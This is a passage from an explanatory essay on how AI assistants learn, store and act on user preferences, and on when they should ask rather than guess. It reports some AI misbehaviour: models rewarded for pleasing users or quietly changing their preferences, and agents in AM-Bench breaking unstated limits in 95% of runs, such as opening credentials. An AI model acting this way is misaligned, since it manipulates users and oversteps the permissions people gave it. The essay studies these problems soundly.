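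Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models to remove the incentive to please. A simulated user would have a hidden description of her task, and a separate model would judge the result against that description. An assistant that fooled the user into thinking a program worked would gain nothing, because the judge would run tests the user hadn't seen.

This is a good answer for code. For the letter, someone would first have to write down what the head wants, including the tone that she recognises but can't describe. If the description left out the tone, the judge would have no basis for penalising a letter that got it wrong.

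The model may also change the head's preferences. Assistance games usually treat θ as fixed. Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, and that training a system to satisfy preferences it can influence may reward it for changing them. Suppose the model keeps opening its letters with good news. The head moves the bad news up for three quarters, then gets used to the model's order and stops. Her editing has fallen to zero, which is what a method like CIPHER aims for, even though the model has learned nothing about her original taste.

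HabitusMem allows for preferences that change over time, but in its underlying equation, a user's next preferences depend only on her previous ones, not on the assistant's actions. A system built on that equation would record the head's new tolerance for getting good news first as an ordinary change of mind.

Some influence is good. A human assistant might persuade the head that funders trust a charity more when it leads with bad news, and she would be glad that he had. She would know the reason for the change and could reject it. To check whether a model has instead lowered her standards without her noticing, she could occasionally write a letter without looking at its draft and see where she puts the bad news.

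## How AI systems keep and reuse what they learn about a user

When the head asks for the next quarterly letter, her assistant still remembers what she changed in the last one, but a language model can use what it worked out from her edits only if a memory system has stored it and retrieves it.

Memory systems record information about a user during or after a session, retrieve some of it when a new request arrives, and pass it to the model, which acts on it. For example, if a user moves the news of a lost grant to the top of a letter to a foundation and remarks that its director hates surprises, the system might save that remark and retrieve it when the user next asks for a letter to that foundation.

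The system writes that exchange down as a note, such as "Prefers bad news first", which leaves out the foundation and the reason. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant. If the request mentions only "the quarterly letter", a search may return last quarter's figures and miss the note about surprises. Even with the right note in its context window, the model may open with good news by default.

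These losses multiply. If a system writes down 90% of the head's preferences, retrieves 80% of those when they matter and follows 90% of what it retrieves, it follows about 65% of her preferences (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If a letter depends on three preferences and the failures are independent, the system has about a 27% chance of following all three.

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, measured the losses at each stage of writing, updating and finding notes about a user. They generated 3,065 conversation histories between a user and an assistant, averaging about 17 sessions each, and had reviewers check which notes a model should have written, changed and looked up. Given the right notes, 20 language models answered between 79% and 96% of questions about the histories correctly. When the models had to write, update and find the notes themselves, the four proprietary models averaged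 57% and the 16 whose weights anyone can download averaged 48%.

The models wrote down far too little. The open ones captured only 15% of what they should have noted, and a typical history left a model with about 75 notes, compared with about 324 in the reviewed version. Retrieval was also incomplete, even when the models searched a complete and correct set of notes. The best models' top results contained less than 63% of the notes a question required. The first result was nearly always relevant, but the models had trouble finding the rest. A model might find the note that the letter has to fit on one page but miss the one that makes an exception for one foundation.

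Correct answers can hide these failures. On average, about one in seven of the open models' correct answers had no support in the notes they had retrieved. If a model writes a letter that puts the bad news first, as the head prefers, she can't tell from the letter whether the model used a stored note of her preference or guessed.

### What to store

| Design | What the system keeps | What tends to go wrong |
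|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Every word of past sessions | There is too much to read, and irrelevant passages distract the model |
| Extracted facts | Short statements, which the system searches | The search misses statements that don't resemble the request |
| Files of notes | A document that the model reads in full | Notes about one situation affect others |
| Belief records | Claims about the user, with evidence, scope and status | The scope or status may be wrong |
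| Changed weights | A version of the model adjusted for one user | Nobody can read or delete a single preference |

Keeping a user's full history avoids losing information, but it can make some answers worse. Lu and colleagues tested this approach alongside their own system, HabitusMem, using multiple-choice questions about what would suit a particular user. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, scored 44.6% with no history and 56.9% with the full history. But on knowledge questions, its score fell from 64.4% to 51.9%, apparently because the history interfered with answers that the model could have given without it. Processing a long history every time also takes a lot of computation.

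AI systems usually search a user's stored messages and facts instead of reading all of them. The software converts each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the new request. This works well for a question like "What did we tell the foundation about the food bank?" but less well for a preference about tone, which may have come up in a conversation about something else.

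HabitusMem keeps the raw log and rereads it for each request. A small trained model then writes new belief records containing only what is relevant to that request. A remark that seemed unimportant at the time can therefore still influence a letter written months later. The large model scored 53.7% with these records and 48.9% with the best of the other condensed memories.

The most important factor was whether the model writing the records knew the request. When Lu and colleagues hid it, the score fell to about 40%, worse than with no memory. The labels for evidence, scope and status mattered much less, as a version trained to write plain sentences scored only 1.3 points lower on the questions. On a separate test with tasks such as ordering deliveries, the plain version succeeded in all four attempts on 17% of tasks, compared with 13% for the labelled version. It makes sense to record that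 a preference applies to only one foundation, but there isn't yet strong evidence that the labels themselves help.

The delivery test also shows that a model's use of memory can be unreliable across repeated attempts. With an ordinary summary of the user's history, the model completed 61% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only 7% in all four. Lu and colleagues think a summary leaves the model to work out the user's choice again on each run. The head needs a letter that is right every quarter, so the 7% figure is closer to her experience.

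Rereading the log also has limits. The model that writes the records can process only so much text, so on the delivery test it read only the beginning and the most recent part of a long history. It might miss an exception that the head made halfway through five years of letters.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

The main assistants combine several of these designs. In 2024, ChatGPT began keeping a list of facts about the user, which it saved mainly when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT followed remembered preferences 71.3% of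 the time in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025.

Claude saves short files on separate topics during a conversation, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that its chat and its agent for longer tasks use the same files. Each project has a separate memory. The head could give each foundation its own project to keep their preferences separate, but she would then have to teach the one-page rule in every project.

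Gemini remembers details and preferences from past chats, by default in at least some countries, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. With the user's permission, it also draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Users can also bring memories from another assistant. Google's *Make the switch* tells them to ask that assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini. Like a departing employee's handover note, the summary passes on only what the old assistant managed to put into words.

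### When users say what they want

Notes work best when users state their preferences outright. In MultiSessionCollab, a test by Mehri and colleagues, 100 simulated users worked with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five sets, covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Each user had three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. Users kept a draft answer and added to it only when a reply was helpful and fitted their preferences. If a reply didn't fit, they told the assistant so, which used up one of the ten turns available.

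The assistant read all its notes from earlier sessions at the start of each new one. Mehri and colleagues compared this with Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts and searches them. These are the averages for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested:

| Memory | Problems solved | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
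| Notes on preferences | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |

Corrections and messages fell fastest over the first five sessions, probably because of how the test was designed. Each user has only three preferences, they never change, and the user states one whenever the assistant breaks it. If each preference had a 50% chance of coming up in a session, the assistant would have heard half of them after one session and 97% after five, leaving little to learn in the other 15. The head's preferences will take longer to learn, because some of them come up only when a grant falls through or a donor asks for anonymity.

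The assistant with notes still needed about two corrections per session. Missing knowledge can't be the main reason, because an assistant that had the user's preferences from the start did no better overall. The assistants also had trouble following preferences they knew while solving a problem.

The small model did worse with notes until it was trained to write better ones. Its untrained notes barely reduced the number of corrections it needed. After training, it needed 2.0 corrections per session instead of 2.6. The untrained notes had evidently given it more to read but little information about what users wanted.

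The 19 people in the follow-up study saw a similar benefit. By their third coding session, a typical conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. However, they were acting on preferences they had adopted for the study, and they found that remembered preferences worked less well than ones they had just restated.

### When users only react

Most people don't state their preferences so clearly. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what a memory system can learn from reactions alone. Their benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users, each with 99 sessions of work and personal tasks over four months. Each user has 14 preferences about how an assistant should help, such as how much it explains, whether it acts without asking and whether it sends reminders. Each preference can differ between work and home, so the system has 28 settings to learn per user.

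The users never name a setting. A user who dislikes reminders might object when the assistant sends one, and the assistant has to work out what the objection means. Li and colleagues based the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* but changed their names, workplaces and other details so that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the shows.

At the end, each assistant faced a new task for every setting and chose how to behave. Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. Simple search looks through raw messages, whereas MemOS and Mem0 search their stored memories. The last two columns cover only preferences that differed between work and home, or that changed, and count a preference as correct only if the assistant got both halves right.

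| Memory | Correct choices | Right both at work and at home | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple search | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Four months of history made no difference to the assistants that searched their memories. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined a sample of the text the assistants were working from when they chose. That text included a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases with the three search-based systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. The searches mostly returned records of earlier sessions, such as which tasks the assistant had done and for whom.

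In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all four memories contained the objection. When a similar situation came up, simple search returned the old reminder but not the objection, and the assistant chose to be proactive again. The file worked because the assistant read all of it every time instead of relying on a search to find the right line.

Mem0 did help in MultiSessionCollab, so searching for preferences can help. There, a user who wanted short answers said so, which an assistant could store almost unchanged and apply to every later problem. "I didn't need telling about that" is harder to use. It could refer to this reminder, reminders at work or any message the user didn't ask for, and it probably shares few words with a later request. The assistants in MemPABench also had fewer chances to learn, since most settings came up in only three of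 the 99 sessions.

The two tests also differ in whether a user's preferences depend on context. In MultiSessionCollab, each user had three preferences that applied everywhere, so an assistant could safely apply its notes to everything. In MemPABench, about a third of preferences differed between work and home, and for these the assistant did worse with the file than with no memory. In 27% of these cases, it used the preference from the wrong context. For example, one user asked it during a personal task to deal with one thing at a time. This was recorded in the file as a general rule, and the assistant then applied it at work, where the user wanted it to organise several topics together.

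Only 18 preferences differed in this way, so the drop from 21.8% to 14.4% could be chance. Still, when a file is always shown, the system doesn't have to search for notes, but it needs some other way to avoid applying them where they don't belong.

The assistants also found it harder to learn preferences about what they did than preferences about how they wrote. With every kind of memory, they did worst on preferences about how to ask for information and how to handle several topics at once. This may matter more in delegation than in chat, because a delegator can skim past a long reply but can't easily undo an action the delegate took without asking.

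### When preferences change

Memories go out of date in different ways. A trip ends on a known date, so software can update the memory without hearing from the user again. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But software can't work out from the date that the head has changed her mind about naming donors.

In MemPABench, each user changed five settings after something went wrong, such as a message going out too early. An assistant that kept making the same choice could not be right both before and after a change. The file more than doubled the share of changes that the assistants followed, but they still missed about three in four changes.

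Deleting old notes too readily is as bad as keeping them too long. In Tao and colleagues' tests, about 80% of the deletions that models made were wrong, even though the models had the correct earlier notes. If the head says, "Let's have two pages this time," because the charity has lost its largest funder, a model that deletes the one-page rule will send two pages next quarter as well.

Marking a note as replaced is safer than deleting it, because the model can restore the old preference if the change proves temporary. HabitusMem's records include this mark and a separate one for claims that the user has asked the assistant to stop using. The second mark is useful because a withdrawn claim may still be true. For example, the head may not want the model to mention her dislike of a trustee, even though she still dislikes him.

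### Notes or new weights

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, doubts that notes can replace experience. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that language models don't get better over time in this way. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and writing down what she did wrong for the next student. He argued that nobody could learn to play Charlie Parker just by reading those notes, however good they became.

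Patel granted that a model can learn his taste while they work on an essay together, but it loses this understanding when the session ends. He expected written summaries to be a brittle substitute outside software engineering. His argument is close to Polanyi's, since a summary can include only what someone can put into words about an experience.

The saxophone comparison is less convincing for letters, though. A student who has never played lacks the skill, whereas a language model can already write a good letter and needs to learn which good letter the head wants. The notes can also include examples instead of instructions. Her old letters and edits are text, so the model can read them directly, including whatever she couldn't explain about them.

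The benchmarks also suggest that many current failures come from poor note-keeping, which could improve without changing the model's weights for each user. When given the right notes, models answered most of Tao and colleagues' questions correctly, and assistants in MemPABench chose the right setting 99% of the time when they were told what it was.

But the assistants didn't always follow the setting they had correctly chosen. For five of the settings, including short replies and keeping the reasoning hidden, telling the assistant what the user wanted raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that a judge rated as following the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. In one case, an assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. This is the best evidence here for Patel's side, because it shows that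 a note can inform a model of a preference without changing its usual behaviour.

Changing the model's weights might break those habits, and DITTO's results with a few example emails are encouraging. But adjusting a model for every user is expensive, and training it on one thing can damage its ability to do others. Even summaries are expensive at this scale. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for its new memory to about a fifth before it could offer the feature to free users.

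Much of the recent research trains models to take useful notes about any user, but keeps what they learn about a particular user in text rather than in the model's weights. Mehri and colleagues' training and HabitusMem both work this way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 218 papers in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* and found that researchers increasingly train models to manage their own memory.

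For the charity's letter, that is probably enough to handle the page limit, the order of the news and the donors' names. The case for changing the model's weights is stronger for the head's sense of tone and for any habit the model keeps repeating after she corrects it.

### Reading and deleting the notes

If the head reads the model's notes, she might find that the note "bad news first" no longer includes the name of the foundation, or that the model has recorded one of its own suggestions as her instruction. Claude lists everything it remembers by topic, and she can edit or delete each entry. ChatGPT shows a summary that she can correct, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary doesn't include everything, and the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

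When an AI system saves a note about a user, it creates a second copy of the information, which makes the information harder to delete completely. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation doesn't remove the memories that came from it. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chat is deleted, so a user may have to delete the memory, the original chat and any file that contains the information. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" makes the information less likely to come up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

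Information from a connected app can remain available to Gemini through either the app or past chats, so Google tells users to disconnect the app and also delete the chats that mention the information. A system like HabitusMem would have a similar problem because it regenerates its records from the log for each request. Deleting a record would have no effect while the original conversation remained in the log.

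The companies also differ in what they store. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can change this, but Claude won't save some things, including government ID numbers and criminal history, even if they ask. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that a user has shared. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. It doesn't use those from business accounts by default.

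An employer may be able to access the notes Claude keeps about an employee who uses a work account. The owner of an organisation's Claude account can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export memory data. If an employee tells Claude that his boss is hard to please, an administrator may be able to read that later.

The user controls all these settings, but the notes are often about other people. To keep a donor's name out of the letters, a memory system has to store his name along with his wish for anonymity. The head can read and delete that note, but the donor has no way of knowing it exists.

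## When an AI system should ask and when it should guess

A model's notes on the head won't cover every choice, however good they are. If the charity loses a grant for the first time, for instance, the model has no record of where she puts that kind of news. It can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question before acting, to settle what the instruction left open.

A right guess costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong and *L* is the cost of a wrong one, guessing costs p × L on average. A question costs *q*, mostly the time and attention of the person who answers it, and it costs that much even if the guess would have been right. So if the answer settles the matter, the model should ask when

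p × L > q

The decision-theoretic form of this rule comes from Horvitz (1999). *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Opening the calendar without asking is the best option if the user wants an appointment and the worst if not, and asking falls in between. As the probability rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

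A delegate who has been told to write a letter has to do something, so only the second threshold matters. The rule above gives that threshold when a right guess is worth 0, a wrong guess is worth −L, and a question is worth −q.

### Forty minutes against five

Suppose fixing a mistake about the page limit, the order of the news or the donors' names takes 40 minutes, whether one is wrong or all three. Dealing with one message that asks about all three takes five minutes.

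| How sure the delegate is of each choice | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected loss from guessing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a stranger) | 87.5% | 35 minutes | Ask |
| 90% | 27.1% | 10.8 minutes | Ask |
| 97% | 8.7% | 3.5 minutes | Guess |

Guessing and asking break even when the chance of a mistake is 12.5%, which means the delegate is about 95.6% sure of each choice. An overconfident delegate will guess when he should ask. If he feels 97% sure of each choice but is right only 80% of the time, guessing loses him nearly 20 minutes on average.

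The result in the middle row holds only if one five-minute question covers all three choices. If each choice needed its own question, asking about all three would take 15 minutes, which is more than the 10.8 he expects to lose by guessing. Asking about just one would lower his chance of a mistake from 27.1% to 19%, which saves only 3.2 minutes, less than the five the question takes. He would do better to guess, while the stranger should still ask about all three.

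Now suppose the delegate sends the letter instead of handing over a draft. If it names the donor who wanted anonymity, nobody can take it back, and the apologies might take ten hours. Even the delegate in the last row now has an expected loss of 52 minutes, so he should ask. He would have to be about 99.7% sure of each choice before guessing made sense. (Whether he may send letters at all is a separate matter of consent.)

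The rule assumes that the answer removes any chance of a mistake. If it only reduces that chance from *p* to *p′*, the question is worth (p − p′) × L. The head can answer yes or no when asked whether to name donors. But if asked how frank the letter should sound, she may reply "frank, but not alarming", which hardly reduces the chance of getting the tone wrong.

### Answers that are still useful next quarter

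So far, the calculation covers only this quarter's letter. Suppose the head corrects small mistakes herself and doesn't mention them. A delegate who is 97% sure of each choice then runs the same risk every quarter. His expected loss over four letters is 14 minutes, so a five-minute question is worth asking after all. If the same doubt would arise *n* times, asking is worthwhile when n × p × L > q.

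If she always tells him what she changed, this advantage mostly disappears, because he would learn from his first mistake anyway. But he can learn more from an answer than from a correction. If he asks about length, she might mention the exception for losing a major funder, which he wouldn't learn from years of one-page letters.

The model has to save the answer for the next time the question comes up. Li and colleagues list repeated questions among the things that make a capable assistant a burden, and without a saved answer she loses five minutes every quarter.

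### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users were three times as likely as the models to clarify something (6% of turns against 2%) and about sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request.

These ratios compare users with models, but the two have different roles in a conversation. In a third set of conversations, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The rate of misunderstandings is more informative. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% with human assistants, though the tasks differed. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

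Shaikh and Mozannar's team then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from the ChatGPT logs. A trained predictor had estimated from each request alone whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or add something. Models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly asked nothing on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but took the right initiative on only about 2% of the others. They averaged 23% overall, worse than choosing at random. A small open model reached 54% when instructed to ask whenever the predictor flagged a likely problem, so these models were able to ask but did not do so by default.

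A model that fails to ask may have missed the ambiguity, or recognised it and answered anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on trivia such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they just had to answer, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of them. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

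Newer models ask more often, but they differ a great deal. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often each model asked, and the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts, without and then with the user.

| Model | Asked, office-tool tasks | Completed, without and with user | Asked, coding tasks | Completed, without and with user |
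|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points from asking, while models that rarely asked gained almost nothing. But it also asked when it didn't need to. In a fifth of the office-tool tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves, yet GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything.

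Pu and colleagues also varied the prompt's description of how available the user was for questions. When the prompt described a user who was waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the model asked 124. Questions then improved its average progress by 17 points instead of 26, but the improvement per question was larger. The head could likewise tell a model that she'd rather fix a draft than answer questions, unless they're about donors.

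### Stuck, or about to do damage

Models don't seem to weigh the other side of the rule, the cost of a mistake, nearly so well. *AM-Bench* covered newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, in 20,160 runs. When the instructions left out the goal, agents finished only 14% of tasks, partly because some stopped to ask. The researchers estimated that answers to those questions would have raised the success rate by 24 points. (They gave no actual answers, and assumed that an agent with an answer would do as well as one with complete instructions.)

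When the instructions left out the limits on what agents could do, the agents finished 78% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke those limits in 95% of runs. They asked so few questions that answering them would have raised the success rate by only three points. An agent can't know an unstated rule, but some of the forbidden steps, such as opening protected profiles and credentials, seem worth asking about.

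Agents mostly asked about missing goals, which stop the work, rather than missing limits, which don't. A model writing the head's letter may therefore ask which quarter to cover, though a wrong guess would take a minute to fix, and not ask whether it may quote from a donor's private email.

The choice of harness, the software that manages a model's tools and context, affected how often agents asked more than the choice of model did. Each model ran in four harnesses. In three of them, agents asked in 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth they asked in 27%.

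Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that models ask more questions when tasks are harder. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

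### Feeling understood

Questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, then gave a recommendation that followed their answers. It gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement.

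| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood … [what] mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of this is a real benefit, because the recommendations fit people's preferences better after the AI asked questions, and fewer people asked for changes for reasons of taste. But a good fit with their preferences was no evidence that the recommendations met the requirements, and people checked less.

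The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. In one case, it asked whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended one they could install but that would arrive in two weeks, although they needed it within one. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault like this, but 43% when the fault was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so they seem to have felt this particular matter was settled.

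The study can't separate the effect of asking participants questions from the effect of showing them a recommendation that fits their answers. Participants also didn't have to live with the flat or the lock, and people may check more carefully when they have to live with the result.

Still, the result suggests that *q* is more than the time it takes to answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the letter contains some other mistake, such as a wrong figure for the lost grant, which would take ten hours to fix if it reached the funders. If being asked makes the head 13 percentage points more likely to let a mistake through, as in the experiment, the question adds an expected 0.05 × 0.13 × 600 minutes, or about four minutes. That nearly doubles *q* for a question that takes five minutes to answer. Asking is still just barely worthwhile for the delegate who is 90% sure of each choice.

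Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should do extra checks on the topics it has asked about, because users look at those least.

### Why training favours guessing

Su and Cardie think models don't point out ambiguity because of what training rewards. Human raters score replies for how helpful they seem, and a confident answer seems more helpful than a question, especially if the rater sees only one reply. The benefit of a question shows only in the next reply. Shaikh and Mozannar's team add that models tend to answer directly even before they are trained to follow instructions, probably because the text they learn from contains so many direct answers.

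One remedy is to reward the model for what its question leads to. In STaR-GATE (2024), a model questions a simulated user whose preferences are hidden from it. A second model that can see those preferences writes a good answer, and training favours the questions that make this answer more likely. CollabLLM (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and scores the reply by how the whole conversation turns out, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a good answer several turns later.

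These methods need some way to discourage pointless questions, or the model will learn to ask about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that concern a real gap (precision) with the share of gaps that the agent asks about (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three gaps. An agent that finds all three by asking 50 questions has perfect recall but only 6% precision, so it scores 0.11. An agent that finds two of the gaps with two questions scores 0.8. Training on a reward based on this score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's judgment about when to seek help. But the score counts all gaps equally, and under the rule a gap that could expose a donor's name matters much more than one about the font.

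*CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure matters more, because methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in how accurately they chose when to ask.

How useful an answer is also depends on when the model asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that methods for learning whether to ask usually assume that an answer is equally useful at any point in the task. If the model asks about the page limit when the letter is half written, some rework is already unavoidable, so the answer saves less. Asking everything at the start isn't ideal either, because some gaps only become visible during the work. For example, the model wouldn't think to ask how to describe a merger before finding it in the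 minutes.

### Asking too much

The head delegates the letter to save time, and answering twelve questions about it would take an hour. Extra questions can also make the result worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that the answers to additional questions added irrelevant or unusable information to the model's context, which offset any benefit from asking.

Some questions don't help because the user can't answer them. Most of these experiments use a simulated user who has the missing details written down and replies at once. A real user may be in a meeting, may not have decided what she wants, or may be unable to put it into words. She may also answer hastily to get rid of the question, and the model will then record her answer as her considered view.

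People also differ in how much they mind being asked. One head might welcome three questions in a morning, while another would think the job wasn't being done. So *q* is an implicit preference too, and a model has to learn it. LookOut let users set their own thresholds, and Horvitz noted that unwanted action is more disruptive when someone is deep in another task. The program also learned to wait longer before offering help with long emails, because users took longer to be ready for it.

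### Showing a draft instead

The 40 minutes of rework in the example were an assistant's time. A language model can rewrite a one-page letter in less than a minute, so a wrong guess mainly wastes the time the head spends reading the draft and saying what to change. If this takes eight minutes and the model has a 90% chance of getting each choice right, guessing wastes only 2.2 minutes on average, and the model should write the draft without asking. If the model has no information about what she wants, guessing wastes seven minutes on average, and the model should still ask first.

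Drafts also help where questions fail, as with the head's sense of tone or the donor whose anonymity she didn't think to mention.

One of Horvitz's principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to choose the day. Similarly, a model that is unsure how to present a lost grant could write two versions of that paragraph before it writes the rest of the letter.

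For longer work, finding a misunderstanding only after the draft is complete wastes a lot of time and effort. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* points out that someone who gets a long research report on slightly the wrong question has to read it, work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and wait for the agent to do the research again.

A model can also state its assumptions and continue ("I've kept it to one page and left out the donors' names"). If the assumptions are right, the head doesn't need to reply. In the same study, research agents that noticed a gap usually did this instead of asking. But in three of four conditions, the missing information hurt their answers more than it hurt those of agents that noticed nothing. This may be because agents noticed only the more serious gaps. The study also scored only the first answer, so it couldn't measure the main advantage of stating assumptions,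 which is that the user can correct them.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer correcting work to approving it in advance. Anthropic found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

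Guessing relies on the user being able to see the mistake. The head will notice if the bad news is in the wrong place, but if the model has left out a failed project, the draft may read well without it. It is therefore more useful for the model to ask which projects to include than where to put the bad news.

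## When an inferred preference is mistaken for permission

An AI assistant that handles someone's email may know that they dislike cold sales pitches, but this doesn't authorize it to decline them. The user might prefer to ignore a pitch, or to answer one personally because it came from a friend. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish what an assistant knows about a user from what the two have agreed.

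In one example, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. One user accepts, while another moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and check with the second. If its memory holds the same note for both ("decline sales pitches"), it can't tell which one gave permission.

Agreements also have limits. A user might let the assistant decline pitches, but only from software companies. And people can agree to things they don't particularly want. The head of the charity might agree that the treasurer sees every letter before it goes out, though she finds this tiresome. An assistant working only from her preferences would send the letters without showing them to the treasurer.

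### The same offer with different answers

Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios around ten invented users. In each scenario, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and weeks or months later a situation arises that the arrangement would cover. In 70 scenarios, the later action is costly or irreversible. Each scenario has five versions, which makes 800 tests.

In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Months later, the user mentions a colleague's birthday drinks on a free evening.

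| How the user answers the offer | What the assistant should do about the drinks |
|---|---|
| "Perfect, make that the default going forward." | Accept |
| Asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask first |
| Agrees, but only for friends from painting class | Ask first |
| Agrees, then later tells it to ask before replying | Ask first |

In the fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. The rest of the history, 18 sessions over several months, stays the same.

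An assistant that always asked would get most of these rows right without understanding anything. Chen and colleagues therefore score tests in pairs. A pair scores 1 if the assistant takes the right action in both tests and 0 otherwise. One kind of pair compares an accepted offer with an ignored one. The other kind tests the limits of an agreement, so the assistant should accept an invitation from a painting-class friend but ask about one from the colleague.

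Suppose an assistant ignores the user's answer and goes ahead with probability *a*. It gets both halves of a pair right with probability *a* × (1 − *a*), which is highest, at 25%, when the assistant decides by tossing a fair coin.

The table shows how often four models got both halves right with either the full history in the context window or the best of four memory systems.

| Model | Accepted or ignored: full history | Accepted or ignored: best memory | Limits: full history | Limits: best memory |
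|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9% | 10% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 14% | 23% | 30% | 32% |
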